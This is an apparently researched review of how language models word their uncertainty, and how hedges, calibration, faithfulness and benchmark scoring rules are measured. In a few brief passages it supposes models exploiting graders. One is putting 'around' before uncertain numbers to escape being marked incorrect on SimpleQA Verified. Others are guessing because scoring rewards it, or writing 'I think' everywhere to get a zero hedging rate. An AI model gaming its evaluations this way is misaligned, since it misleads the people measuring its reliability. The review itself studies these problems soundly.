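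The AUROC was 0.56, partly because the models hedged only 200 of their 1,169 answers. Even if all 200 had been wrong, splitting the answers into hedged and unhedged would have given an AUROC of only about 0.69, because most of the wrong answers would still have been unhedged, like the right ones. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have reduced the number of hedges.

The "unhedged" answers also include some with weak hedges. The coders used three categories. "Hedged" was for phrases such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" was for words such as "definitely". The middle category, "qualified", included "likely" and "generally" along with every plain statement, so a wrong answer that contained "likely" counts among the 75.3%. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that this category includes some weak hedges but don't say how many. A coding scheme that separated "likely"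 from plain statements might have produced a different AUROC.

These categories were hard to apply. Two of the researchers coded the replies, and on the sample they both coded, their agreement on hedging was at first 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions and coding hedging again, they reached 1.0 on 359 replies. They had evidently settled on a common rule, but another pair of coders might have settled on a different one.

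The two coders agreed closely on which answers were correct (kappa 0.853), but agreement did not make their labels accurate. Both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rubric. An AI-assisted audit changed 247 labels, so figures from an earlier release of the study are out of date. The main results still include 14 questions that referred to answer options the models never saw, which made even the complete form of these questions unanswerable. Without them, the error rates are 34.1% and 48.8%.

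A hedge code also misses doubt about what an incomplete question means. A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has guessed which chief the user means. A search for fixed phrases found that only 27 of the 471 answers to such questions stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information. "I think it was the Apache" expresses some doubt without showing what it is about, while "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache" states the assumption so that the user can correct it.

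### Hard questions and other clues

An AUROC above 0.5 can overstate how useful hedges are. Suppose a model writes "possibly" in every answer about tax law and "almost certainly" in every answer about geography. If it is less accurate on tax law, the AUROC across both topics will be above 0.5, even though the hedges don't help a reader choose between two answers about tax law. Computing AUROC within each topic removes much of this effect.

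The text of an answer can also contain signs of error besides hedges. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate program trained to predict whether a model's answer is right, with an AUROC of 0.863. Removing hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" from the answers left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.864, so hedges contributed very little to the program's performance. Adding such words lowered the AUROC to 0.857 and the predicted chance of being right by about six points on average. Part of the program's success came from recognising hard questions, but its AUROC was still 0.742 in a check designed to rule that out. A person reading a single answer has no such program, so even a weak hedge may be useful.

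### Hedges on request

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence. The other added that if the model was uncertain, it should hedge its answer precisely.

To turn the replies into numbers, Tao and colleagues first built a set of rated sentences. Four models wrote answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence, from "Ken Noda was 20" to refusals. Online workers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. The researchers then discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the sentence's confidence level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final test set has 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings each.

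They trained a small language model, called a mapper, to predict the ratings. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with 13 or 14 for GPT-5 when simply asked for a score. It took about a second on a job that took GPT-5 eleven minutes. The 7-point figure probably understates the error, because the filter had removed much of the disagreement between people. Only 64 of the test sentences express high confidence, yet a model that rarely hedges produces mostly such sentences. If the mapper scores plain statements a few points too high or too low, that model's measured calibration error shifts by nearly as much.

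The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. GPT-5 mini, for example, answered about 20% of them correctly.

| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, hedges requested | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, hedges requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
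| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With the plain prompt, the ten models' average AUROC was 0.56, the same as in the study by Sadi and colleagues, which used different models, questions and coding. Asking for hedges raised the average to about 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most. GPT-5 hardly changed, but its hedges improved substantially when it could reason longer before answering. Three of the models were also tested on two easier sets of questions, and asking for hedges helped there too. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need a prompt to express it.

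The calibration errors alone would not support that conclusion. When a model is right only a fifth of the time, adding almost any hedge, even the same one to every answer, brings its wording closer to its accuracy. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.48 on SimpleQA but only 0.25 on NQ-Open, where it was right nearly 60% of the time. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because adding the same hedge to every answer could not produce it.

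Refusals make even that evidence harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues left answers such as "I don't know" out of the calibration error but counted them in the AUROC with a confidence of zero. If asking for hedges made a model refuse more of the questions it would have got wrong, its AUROC would rise even if the hedges in its other answers were no better. Evaluators should report the number of refusals under each prompt and the AUROC with refusals excluded.

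Asking a model to hedge doesn't always improve its calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports "limited and inconsistent improvements" from doing so. In one comparison, asking for hedges slightly raised a generalised version of expected calibration error (ECE) for Mistral-7B, a small model, from 0.239 to 0.251.

### When the prompt supplies the hedge

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built a system for questions where the documents or facts given to a model may contradict what it learned in training. The model first writes notes on what it knows. A small trained network then gives each note a confidence score, which determines the note's wording: "I am confident" for scores of 0.8 or higher, "I believe" from 0.5 up to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. Finally, the model answers from the notes and is instructed to match their hedges.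 Pham and Tran checked how often the part of the answer based on the model's own knowledge was right.

| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Right | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

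Accuracy falls with each weaker hedge for both models. Pham and Tran report only this order, without a calibration error, because the words have no numerical value of their own. The counts also overstate the number of independent samples, since the test used four versions of each of 675 questions.

About two thirds of Qwen's answers were plain statements, despite the instruction to hedge, and the evaluator has to decide how to rank them. If they rank equal to "I am confident", which is roughly how a reader might take them, Qwen's AUROC is 0.55. If they rank between "I am confident" and "I believe", where their accuracy puts them, it is 0.62. The second ranking is based on the same answers it is used to evaluate, so the evaluator needs to check it on new ones.

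These hedges mainly test the network that chose the wording. They show that a language model can pass on a useful confidence signal when given one, though Qwen often left it out. They don't show whether either model would write "I believe" in the right places on its own.

### Reporting the two kinds of hedge apart

The AUROC of 0.62 for spontaneous hedges is the better guide to what a person sees after typing an ordinary question into Claude Sonnet 4. The 0.82 for requested hedges shows how informative the model's hedges can be when a developer or careful user asks for them. Quoting only the 0.82 would overstate how informative its everyday hedges are, but the figure is still worth reporting because it shows that asking is an easy way to improve them.

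Pooling the hedges a model volunteers with those it writes on request can give an accuracy figure that is wrong for both. Suppose a model is right in 80% of the answers where it volunteers "probably" and in 60% of those where it writes "probably" on request. With equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 70%, so a dictionary that assigns the word a value of 0.70 will show no error, even though it is off by ten points for each kind. The instruction to hedge may also change the model's answers, so evaluators need to mark correctness again under each prompt.

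Whether a hedge counts as spontaneous depends on the product. If a company's medical chatbot runs with a hidden instruction to express doubt, the hedges are requested, but users see them by default, and a test without that instruction would not measure the answers users get. Training can also lead a model to hedge without being asked. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 examples of answers hedged to match how much its own repeated answers varied. With the plain prompt, its AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.50 to 0.73, above the 0.57 that the original model reached when asked to hedge. On SimpleQA, the trained model reached only 0.58, below the original model's 0.66 when asked to hedge.

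## Testing hedges against the model's own confidence

A model may word an error firmly because it is confident in a wrong answer, which calls for better information, or it may do so even though its answers vary, in which case the wording should show the doubt. An accuracy test doesn't distinguish between these cases. A test of faithful calibration checks only whether the wording matches the model's own confidence.

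Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that it is easier to make a model's hedges match its confidence than to make it hedge only its false claims. Matching requires only that the model detect how confident it is in its answer. To hedge only its false claims, it would have to tell them apart from its true ones, and they doubt that any model can do this perfectly. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC for separating right from wrong factual answers by a model's confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, it could still give those answers, with a warning.

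The test also needs no answer key, so an evaluator can run it on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

The usual procedure comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). It begins by splitting an answer into assertions. If a model calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", it has made two assertions and hedged only the second.

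An LLM judge then rates the decisiveness of each assertion, D, from 0 to 1. D is meant to be the probability that a reader would give the assertion if they had nothing but the answer to go on. For intrinsic confidence, C, the judge counts how many of *k* new answers to the same question contradict the assertion:

C = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ *k*).

Yona and colleagues set *k* to 20. A new answer of "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961", while "Probably 1955" contradicts it. The faithfulness of the assertion is

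F = 1 − |D − C|,

and the score for the whole answer is the average of F over its assertions.

If 3 of 10 new answers contradict a claim, C is 0.70. The table shows the scores for two wordings of the claim, both in this case and if no new answer contradicted it.

| Wording | D | F when C is 0.70 | F when C is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is X" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| "I think it is X" | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

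F falls when a model hedges too much as well as when it hedges too little.

The score for a single claim is rough. If 3 of 10 new answers contradict it, the model's true rate of contradiction could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. With 6 out of 20, the range is 15% to 52%. Averaging over many claims reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because F uses absolute differences. Suppose a model contradicts each claim exactly 30% of the time and its wording conveys a confidence of exactly 0.70. With 20 new answers per claim, these claims would score about 0.92 on average, even though the wording matches the model's true consistency.

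The judge can also make mistakes. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's contradiction decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Rating decisiveness is harder, especially in longer text. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.88 for short statements with a standard hedge, but 0.63 for longer passages.

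### Giving each level of confidence the same weight

Averaging F over all of a model's answers would give some models high scores for never hedging. If every answer is a plain statement, D is always 1 and F equals C, so the average is the model's mean confidence, which could be 0.95 on easy questions.

Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The evaluator sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, averages F within each bin, and then averages the ten bin averages. An always-decisive model gets a low F in the low-confidence bins and a high F in the high-confidence ones, so its overall score is 0.5 however easy the questions are.

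Because each bin counts equally, a few answers can have a large effect. If 900 of 1,000 answers fall in the top bin and the rest are spread evenly, each of the other bins holds about eleven answers and counts as much as the 900. Answers that name no candidate are left out, since they have no D or C. In the 2024 tests, they made up 1% of replies to a plain prompt and 10% of replies to a prompt that asked for hedges.

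Those tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models. With the plain prompt, none hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Their answers were far from stable, however. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the highest average confidence was only about 0.8. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the hedges correlated only weakly with confidence.

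A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline both for a model that is always decisive and for one that picks its decisiveness at random. The second figure is correct only if the model picks between the extremes of 0 and 1. If it gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*, and the answers cover the whole range of confidence evenly, its score is

1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) ÷ 2.

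A model that adds "probably" to everything, with *d* at 0.7, would score 0.71. One that calls every answer a coin toss would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, even though its hedges would be useless. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore reflect only more hedging, which matters when judging methods such as MetaFaith, a set of prompts meant to make hedging more faithful. Alongside cMFG, an evaluator should report the correlation between D and C, or at least the score that the best fixed hedge would get on the same answers.

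### Whether models have a dialect of their own

D depends on how people read hedges, so a low score might only mean that the models use hedges consistently but differently from people. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets, which included factual questions, science exams and tests of logical inference. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence.

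For each hedge, they calculated its marker internal confidence, which is the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it:

marker internal confidence = sum of C over sentences with the hedge ÷ number of those sentences.

The value applies to one model on one dataset. It resembles the values VOCAL fits to hedges, but depends on how stable the answers are rather than how many are right. Sentences without hedges count as a separate marker, and hedges that appear fewer than ten times are left out.

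If a model uses hedges consistently, a hedge's value on one set of questions should predict the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge. Liu and Cohan measured the average error of this prediction, first on new questions from the same dataset and then on questions from a different one. They also measured how widely the hedges' values differ within a dataset, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Finally, they used rank correlation to check whether the hedges keep the same order across datasets. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

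| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Spread of values | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

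The confidence behind GPT-5's hedges is fairly predictable within a dataset, but the prediction error more than doubles on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but its hedges aren't necessarily the most informative, because they all correspond to similar confidence levels. If every hedge stood for a confidence of about 0.9, the confidence would be easy to predict, but readers would learn nothing from which hedge the model chose.

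Most models seem to keep their markers in a stable order when plain sentences are included, but the order is less stable without them in 11 of the 13 models. The exceptions are Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose hedges keep their order quite well. For Qwen3-32B, leaving out plain sentences lowers the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27, so most of the stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

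A reader would have to learn how much confidence each word goes with for a given model and kind of question. When Qwen3-32B writes "probably", its average confidence is 0.58 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. "Possibly" averages 0.86 on SciQ, so it goes with much more stable answers there than "probably" does on SimpleQA. In GPT-5's answers on SciQ, average confidence is 0.74 for plain sentences and 0.81 for those with "most likely", so a reader who took the plain sentences to be more confident would be wrong.

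Question difficulty explains part of this variation. For GPT-5, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy across datasets is 0.63, so the same word tends to go with higher confidence where the questions are easier for the model. People also mean different probabilities by "likely" when they talk about snow in January and in May. Listeners can usually adjust for this because they know the month, but chatbot users seldom know how hard their question is for the model.

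The defence therefore holds only in a weak form. An evaluator who works on one kind of question can build a dictionary of a model's hedges and expect it to be off by about 0.1 on average. An ordinary user would need a different dictionary for each kind of question. The hedges do keep some of their order across datasets. Liu and Cohan give values for six common hedges from Qwen3-32B on all 11 datasets, and the lowest is always for "might" or "possibly". A user can reasonably treat these as the model's weakest hedges, although on one dataset all six values lie between 0.88 and 0.92.

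The list of markers also includes some words that aren't hedges in this sense. In the GPT-5 answer "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", the extraction program counted "often", which changes how many cases the claim covers without lowering the speaker's commitment. The value of "often" on SciQ was 0.89, while the confidence in this sentence was 0.25. Mixing the two kinds of word probably makes a model's dialect look less orderly than it is.

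### Reasoning models and three estimates of confidence

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. If an evaluator samples that reasoning again, the steps and their order may change, which makes it hard to tell which steps contradict each other. Gani and colleagues therefore scored each step separately, comparing its decisiveness with three estimates of the model's confidence. They tested seven models, including non-reasoning versions for comparison, on five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and story comprehension.

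The first estimate, Recurrent Confidence Chain, starts from the probability that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. It uses the model's internal activations to link each step to the previous one, and carries doubt about early steps into later ones. The second, DeepConf, measures how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for the next token. The third, an adapted form of resampling, restarts the model ten times from the same point in its working, and a judge counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

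The table gives the average results for two reasoning models from 2025, along with the correlation between each estimate and the decisiveness of the steps.

| Estimate of confidence | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.21 |
| DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.45 |
| Resampling | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.16 |

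DeepSeek-R1-8B scores as more faithful on the first two estimates, and QwQ-32B does on the third. The estimates also disagree on individual texts. In one legal problem, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier court's holding. Its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by Recurrent Confidence Chain and 0.880 by resampling, so the same text scored 0.870, 0.747 or 0.615 for faithfulness, respectively.

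Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of scale. DeepConf's raw scores have no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided them by 8 and capped the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes a confidence of 0.75. If they had divided by 10, it would have been 0.60, and every comparison with decisiveness would have changed. But scale can't explain the differences in the last column of the table, because those correlations depend only on the order of the scores.

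The faithfulness scores in the table use cMFG\*, a modified version of cMFG. The average confidence of a reasoning model's working often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many of the ten original bins empty. The modified score uses bins with equal numbers of answers, weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers, and leaves out confidence levels the model never reaches. This avoids empty bins but removes the fixed baseline. If a model's confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1.0, it would score 0.8 by always being decisive and 0.9 by always hedging at 0.8. Gani and colleagues describe the models' faithfulness as moderate, but without a baseline for each model, it is hard to tell whether the models did better than a fixed hedge would have.

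The reasoning models often sounded less sure than they were. When confidence was measured with Recurrent Confidence Chain, it exceeded the decisiveness of the wording in 65% of cases and fell short of it in 27%. With DeepConf, the figures were 54% and 31%, and with resampling the split was nearly even. The 2024 models had instead used firm wording for unstable answers.

Training on reasoning examples seems to cause some of the hesitation. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's reasoning contained more self-questioning and correction, and its decisiveness was 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original. But its confidence, as measured by Recurrent Confidence Chain, was slightly higher (0.89 against 0.84).

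The scoring may exaggerate this effect. One of the rated examples in the judge's instructions gives 0.011 to a text that begins "Are you open to changing your view?" A step in which the model asks itself whether it has checked a sum would presumably get a similar rating, even though a question asserts nothing and so can't be over- or underconfident. The scores also cover only the working, so they don't show how faithful the final answer is, which may be the only part a user reads.

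### Whether consistency counts as confidence

The main objection to most of these tests is that a model can repeat a claim without believing it. It might repeat the claim because its training data contained the same sentence thousands of times, or because the claim is an easy mistake to make.

A story problem in the study by Gani and colleagues shows how this can happen. A logbook belongs in the passenger cabin of a plane, but Emily has moved it to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly answered that he would look on the dashboard, with a confidence, measured by resampling, of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the passenger cabin, with a confidence of 0.535. The likely reason is that a short, simple misreading is easy to reproduce, while a long chain of reasoning contains many steps that could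 have gone differently.

Answers can also vary for reasons other than doubt. If a question has two meanings, a model may answer each with full confidence and still seem to contradict itself, which is why Yona and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguous questions. In long answers, a model may leave out a detail because it treats it as optional. Liu and Cohan count a new answer that neither supports nor contradicts a sentence as half a contradiction, so if 8 of 20 new answers repeat a detail and the other 12 leave it out, C is 0.70, even though none of them contradicts it.

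C also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers with one word 70% of the time and another word 30%. At 0.5, the first word's share rises to about 84%, so C rises from 0.70 to 0.84 even though the model hasn't changed. At zero, the answer hardly ever changes and C is close to 1. Liu and Cohan sampled most of their models at 1.0, and Gani and colleagues used 0.8. This difference is one more reason not to compare scores between studies.

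In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues in effect accept that a stable answer can be false. They call errors made with real confidence "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They interpret "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. On this interpretation, C measures exactly what the phrase is supposed to convey to the user, so it doesn't have to measure belief.

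The reply answers the philosophical objection, but a reader is unlikely to interpret the phrase that way. Someone who asks about a medicine and is told "I'm confident it's safe" will take this as a reason to think the drug is safe. The 2024 definition of D reflects this interpretation, since D is the probability the reader gives to the claim being *true*. F therefore compares a probability of truth with a rate of repetition, and the two should match only to the extent that repeated claims tend to be true.

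Answers that change in meaning when someone repeats the question tend to be wrong more often. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. According to the review by Yona and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Unstable answers are therefore a good reason for doubt, and stable ones are some reason for trust, though repeating the question can't expose errors that the model makes every time.

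Another reply is to use several estimates of confidence and trust only the conclusions they share. The results for reasoning models show that there may be few such conclusions, and Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may not have a single signal of uncertainty that its wording could reflect. Two of their three estimates also require access to the model's internal workings or token probabilities. Outsiders see only the text that many commercial models produce, so resampling may be the only one of the three they can use.

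A model can earn a high score without drawing on its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Answers about obscure people probably vary more, so the rule would often produce the right hedge. An evaluator can test for this by comparing answers about equally obscure people. If the hedges still follow C, obscurity can't be the explanation. A more direct test is to alter the model's internal state and see whether its wording changes to match.

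## Scoring hedged and non-committal answers

Most benchmarks mark each answer separately and report an average, which developers use to compare models. The marking rule determines whether a model gains or loses by hedging, guessing or giving a non-committal answer, such as "I don't know" or a list of options without choosing one. Under several widely used rules, "I think it is X" earns the same mark as "It is X", so a model gets no credit for hedging when appropriate.

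### "No comment" as a truthful answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. It therefore also scores how informative each answer is.

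Their results for GPT-3, a model from 2020, show why the second score matters. With an ordinary prompt, 20.4% of its answers were truthful, and 18.2% were both truthful and informative. When the prompt instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the truthful share rose to 58.1%, mostly because it gave more answers that were truthful but uninformative. The share that was both truthful and informative rose only to 21.4%.

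The graders gave each answer one of 13 labels, and each label had a fixed truth score from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues say this score can be read as the probability that the statement is true. The graders used a similar set of labels to score how informative each answer was.

| Kind of answer | Truth | Information |
|---|---|---|
| True, stated plainly and in full | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True, with a hedge | 0.8 | 0.7 |
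| False, with a hedge | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| False, stated plainly and in full | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| "I have no comment", when an answer exists | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its average truth score is *p* when stated plainly and 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, when hedged. Hedging therefore raises the average score when *p* is below 0.5. "Almost certainly" and "possibly" count as the same hedge, and "no comment" scores higher than either a plain or a hedged answer unless the model is certain to be right.

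Even this weight disappears from the main results. The appendix sets a cut-off at 0.5, and any answer at or above it counts as truthful, so hedging a true or false answer doesn't change whether it passes. Lin and colleagues chose the cut-off because graders may disagree about whether an answer is "true", "mostly true" or a "qualified truth", and all three labels fall on the same side of it. The cut-off also passes some odd answers. For example, "No", as a reply to "Why do veins appear blue?", counts as truthful because it has no truth value and so scores exactly 0.5.

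### Right, wrong and not attempted

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates non-committal answers from true ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) keeps these grades but reduces the 4,326 questions to 1,000, corrects some of the reference answers and rewrites the instructions for the language model that does the grading.

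They had the original grader mark the same answers ten times, then read those on which its grades disagreed most to find cases that needed clearer rules. Many of these were soft refusals or hedged answers. Under the new instructions, an answer may hedge and mention several candidates, but it must eventually commit to one, and the grade depends on that candidate. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, and "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" is incorrect. If the model offers three possible pairs of names and says it doesn't know which is right, the grade is "not attempted", even if one pair is Malia and Sasha. Without this rule, a model could get credit by listing guesses until one was right.

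Haas and colleagues also replaced a general instruction about significant figures with an accepted range for each numerical answer. Counts up to about 50 must be exact. Quantities up to about 10,000 usually have a margin of 1%, and larger ones 5%. For example, the recorded number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old instructions but now counts as correct. With the ranges added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's headline score on the same questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

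Under the rules for numbers, an approximator such as "around" can change the grade, but a shield such as "I think" doesn't. Suppose the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. "100,000" is incorrect, and so is "I think it's 100,000", because the hedge doesn't change the number. But "around 100,000" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the correct figure. A model could therefore avoid having some answers marked incorrect by putting "around" before uncertain numbers.

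### What a model loses by withholding an answer

SimpleQA's headline score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, the two shares are *c*/*n* and *c*/*a*. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller share, is

F1 = 2*c* ÷ (*n* + *a*).

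The table shows SimpleQA Verified results for models without a search tool. All values are percentages, and the share of wrong answers is the difference between the first two columns.

| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
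| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5, and it gave far fewer wrong answers in total. Its F1 was about half of GPT-5's because it left nearly two thirds of the questions unanswered.

F1 still rewards a good deal of guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to *a* and, on average, *p* to *c*, where *p* is the chance of being right. This raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1, so models with lower scores gain from less likely guesses. A model with an F1 of 55.6 gains from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right, and a model with an F1 of 28.3 gains from any guess with more than a 14% chance.

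*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same grades for 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as it does for GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Measure | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 64.3% | 58.2% |
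| F1 | 59.7 | 57.6 |

FACTS mainly measures accuracy on all questions, and o3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 even though it answered about 41% of the questions wrong, compared with about 31% for GPT-5. GPT-5 could have matched o3's accuracy by guessing on the questions it skipped and getting one in ten right, but the other nine in ten would have been new errors. Accuracy on attempted questions instead rewards skipping, because a model can reach 100% by answering only one question that it is sure of.

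FACTS and SimpleQA Verified misleadingly use "hedging" to mean answers graded as not attempted. FACTS gives GPT-5 a "hedging rate" of 13.3%, and SimpleQA Verified lists 64.5% of Claude Opus 4's answers as "hedged". A reply such as "I think it's Canberra" isn't counted because it commits to a candidate, so a model could write "I think" in every answer and have a hedging rate of zero.

Ignoring the hedge is reasonable in a test of what a model knows, since "I think it's Canberra" and "It's Canberra" show the same knowledge of geography. This becomes a problem when people treat the score as a measure of honesty about uncertainty, or when developers train a model to do well on the test. Such training does not reward the model for reserving "I think" for its less reliable answers.

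### Stating the price of an error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how their answers are marked. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can never score less than "I don't know" and may score more. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rate such an answer below one that contains errors.

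They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

At a target of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.80 − 0.20 × 3, or 0.20 points on average, by answering. With a 60% chance, it would lose 0.60 points on average, so it should say "I don't know". At exactly 75%, answering and saying "I don't know" have the same average score. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at a target of 0.9. At a target of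 zero, errors have no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

The penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores best. The table shows the SimpleQA Verified results scored under three targets, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Target 0, errors free | Target 0.5, errors cost 1 | Target 0.75, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
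| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

At a target of 0.75, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat all three models. The comparison is unfair because nobody told the models that errors would be penalized. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the target. A good model can then adjust its answers, and an evaluator can check that it answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors as the target rises. With a hidden penalty, no single way of answering is best, and developers can argue endlessly over how large the penalty should be. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have told test-takers about the penalty for wrong answers.

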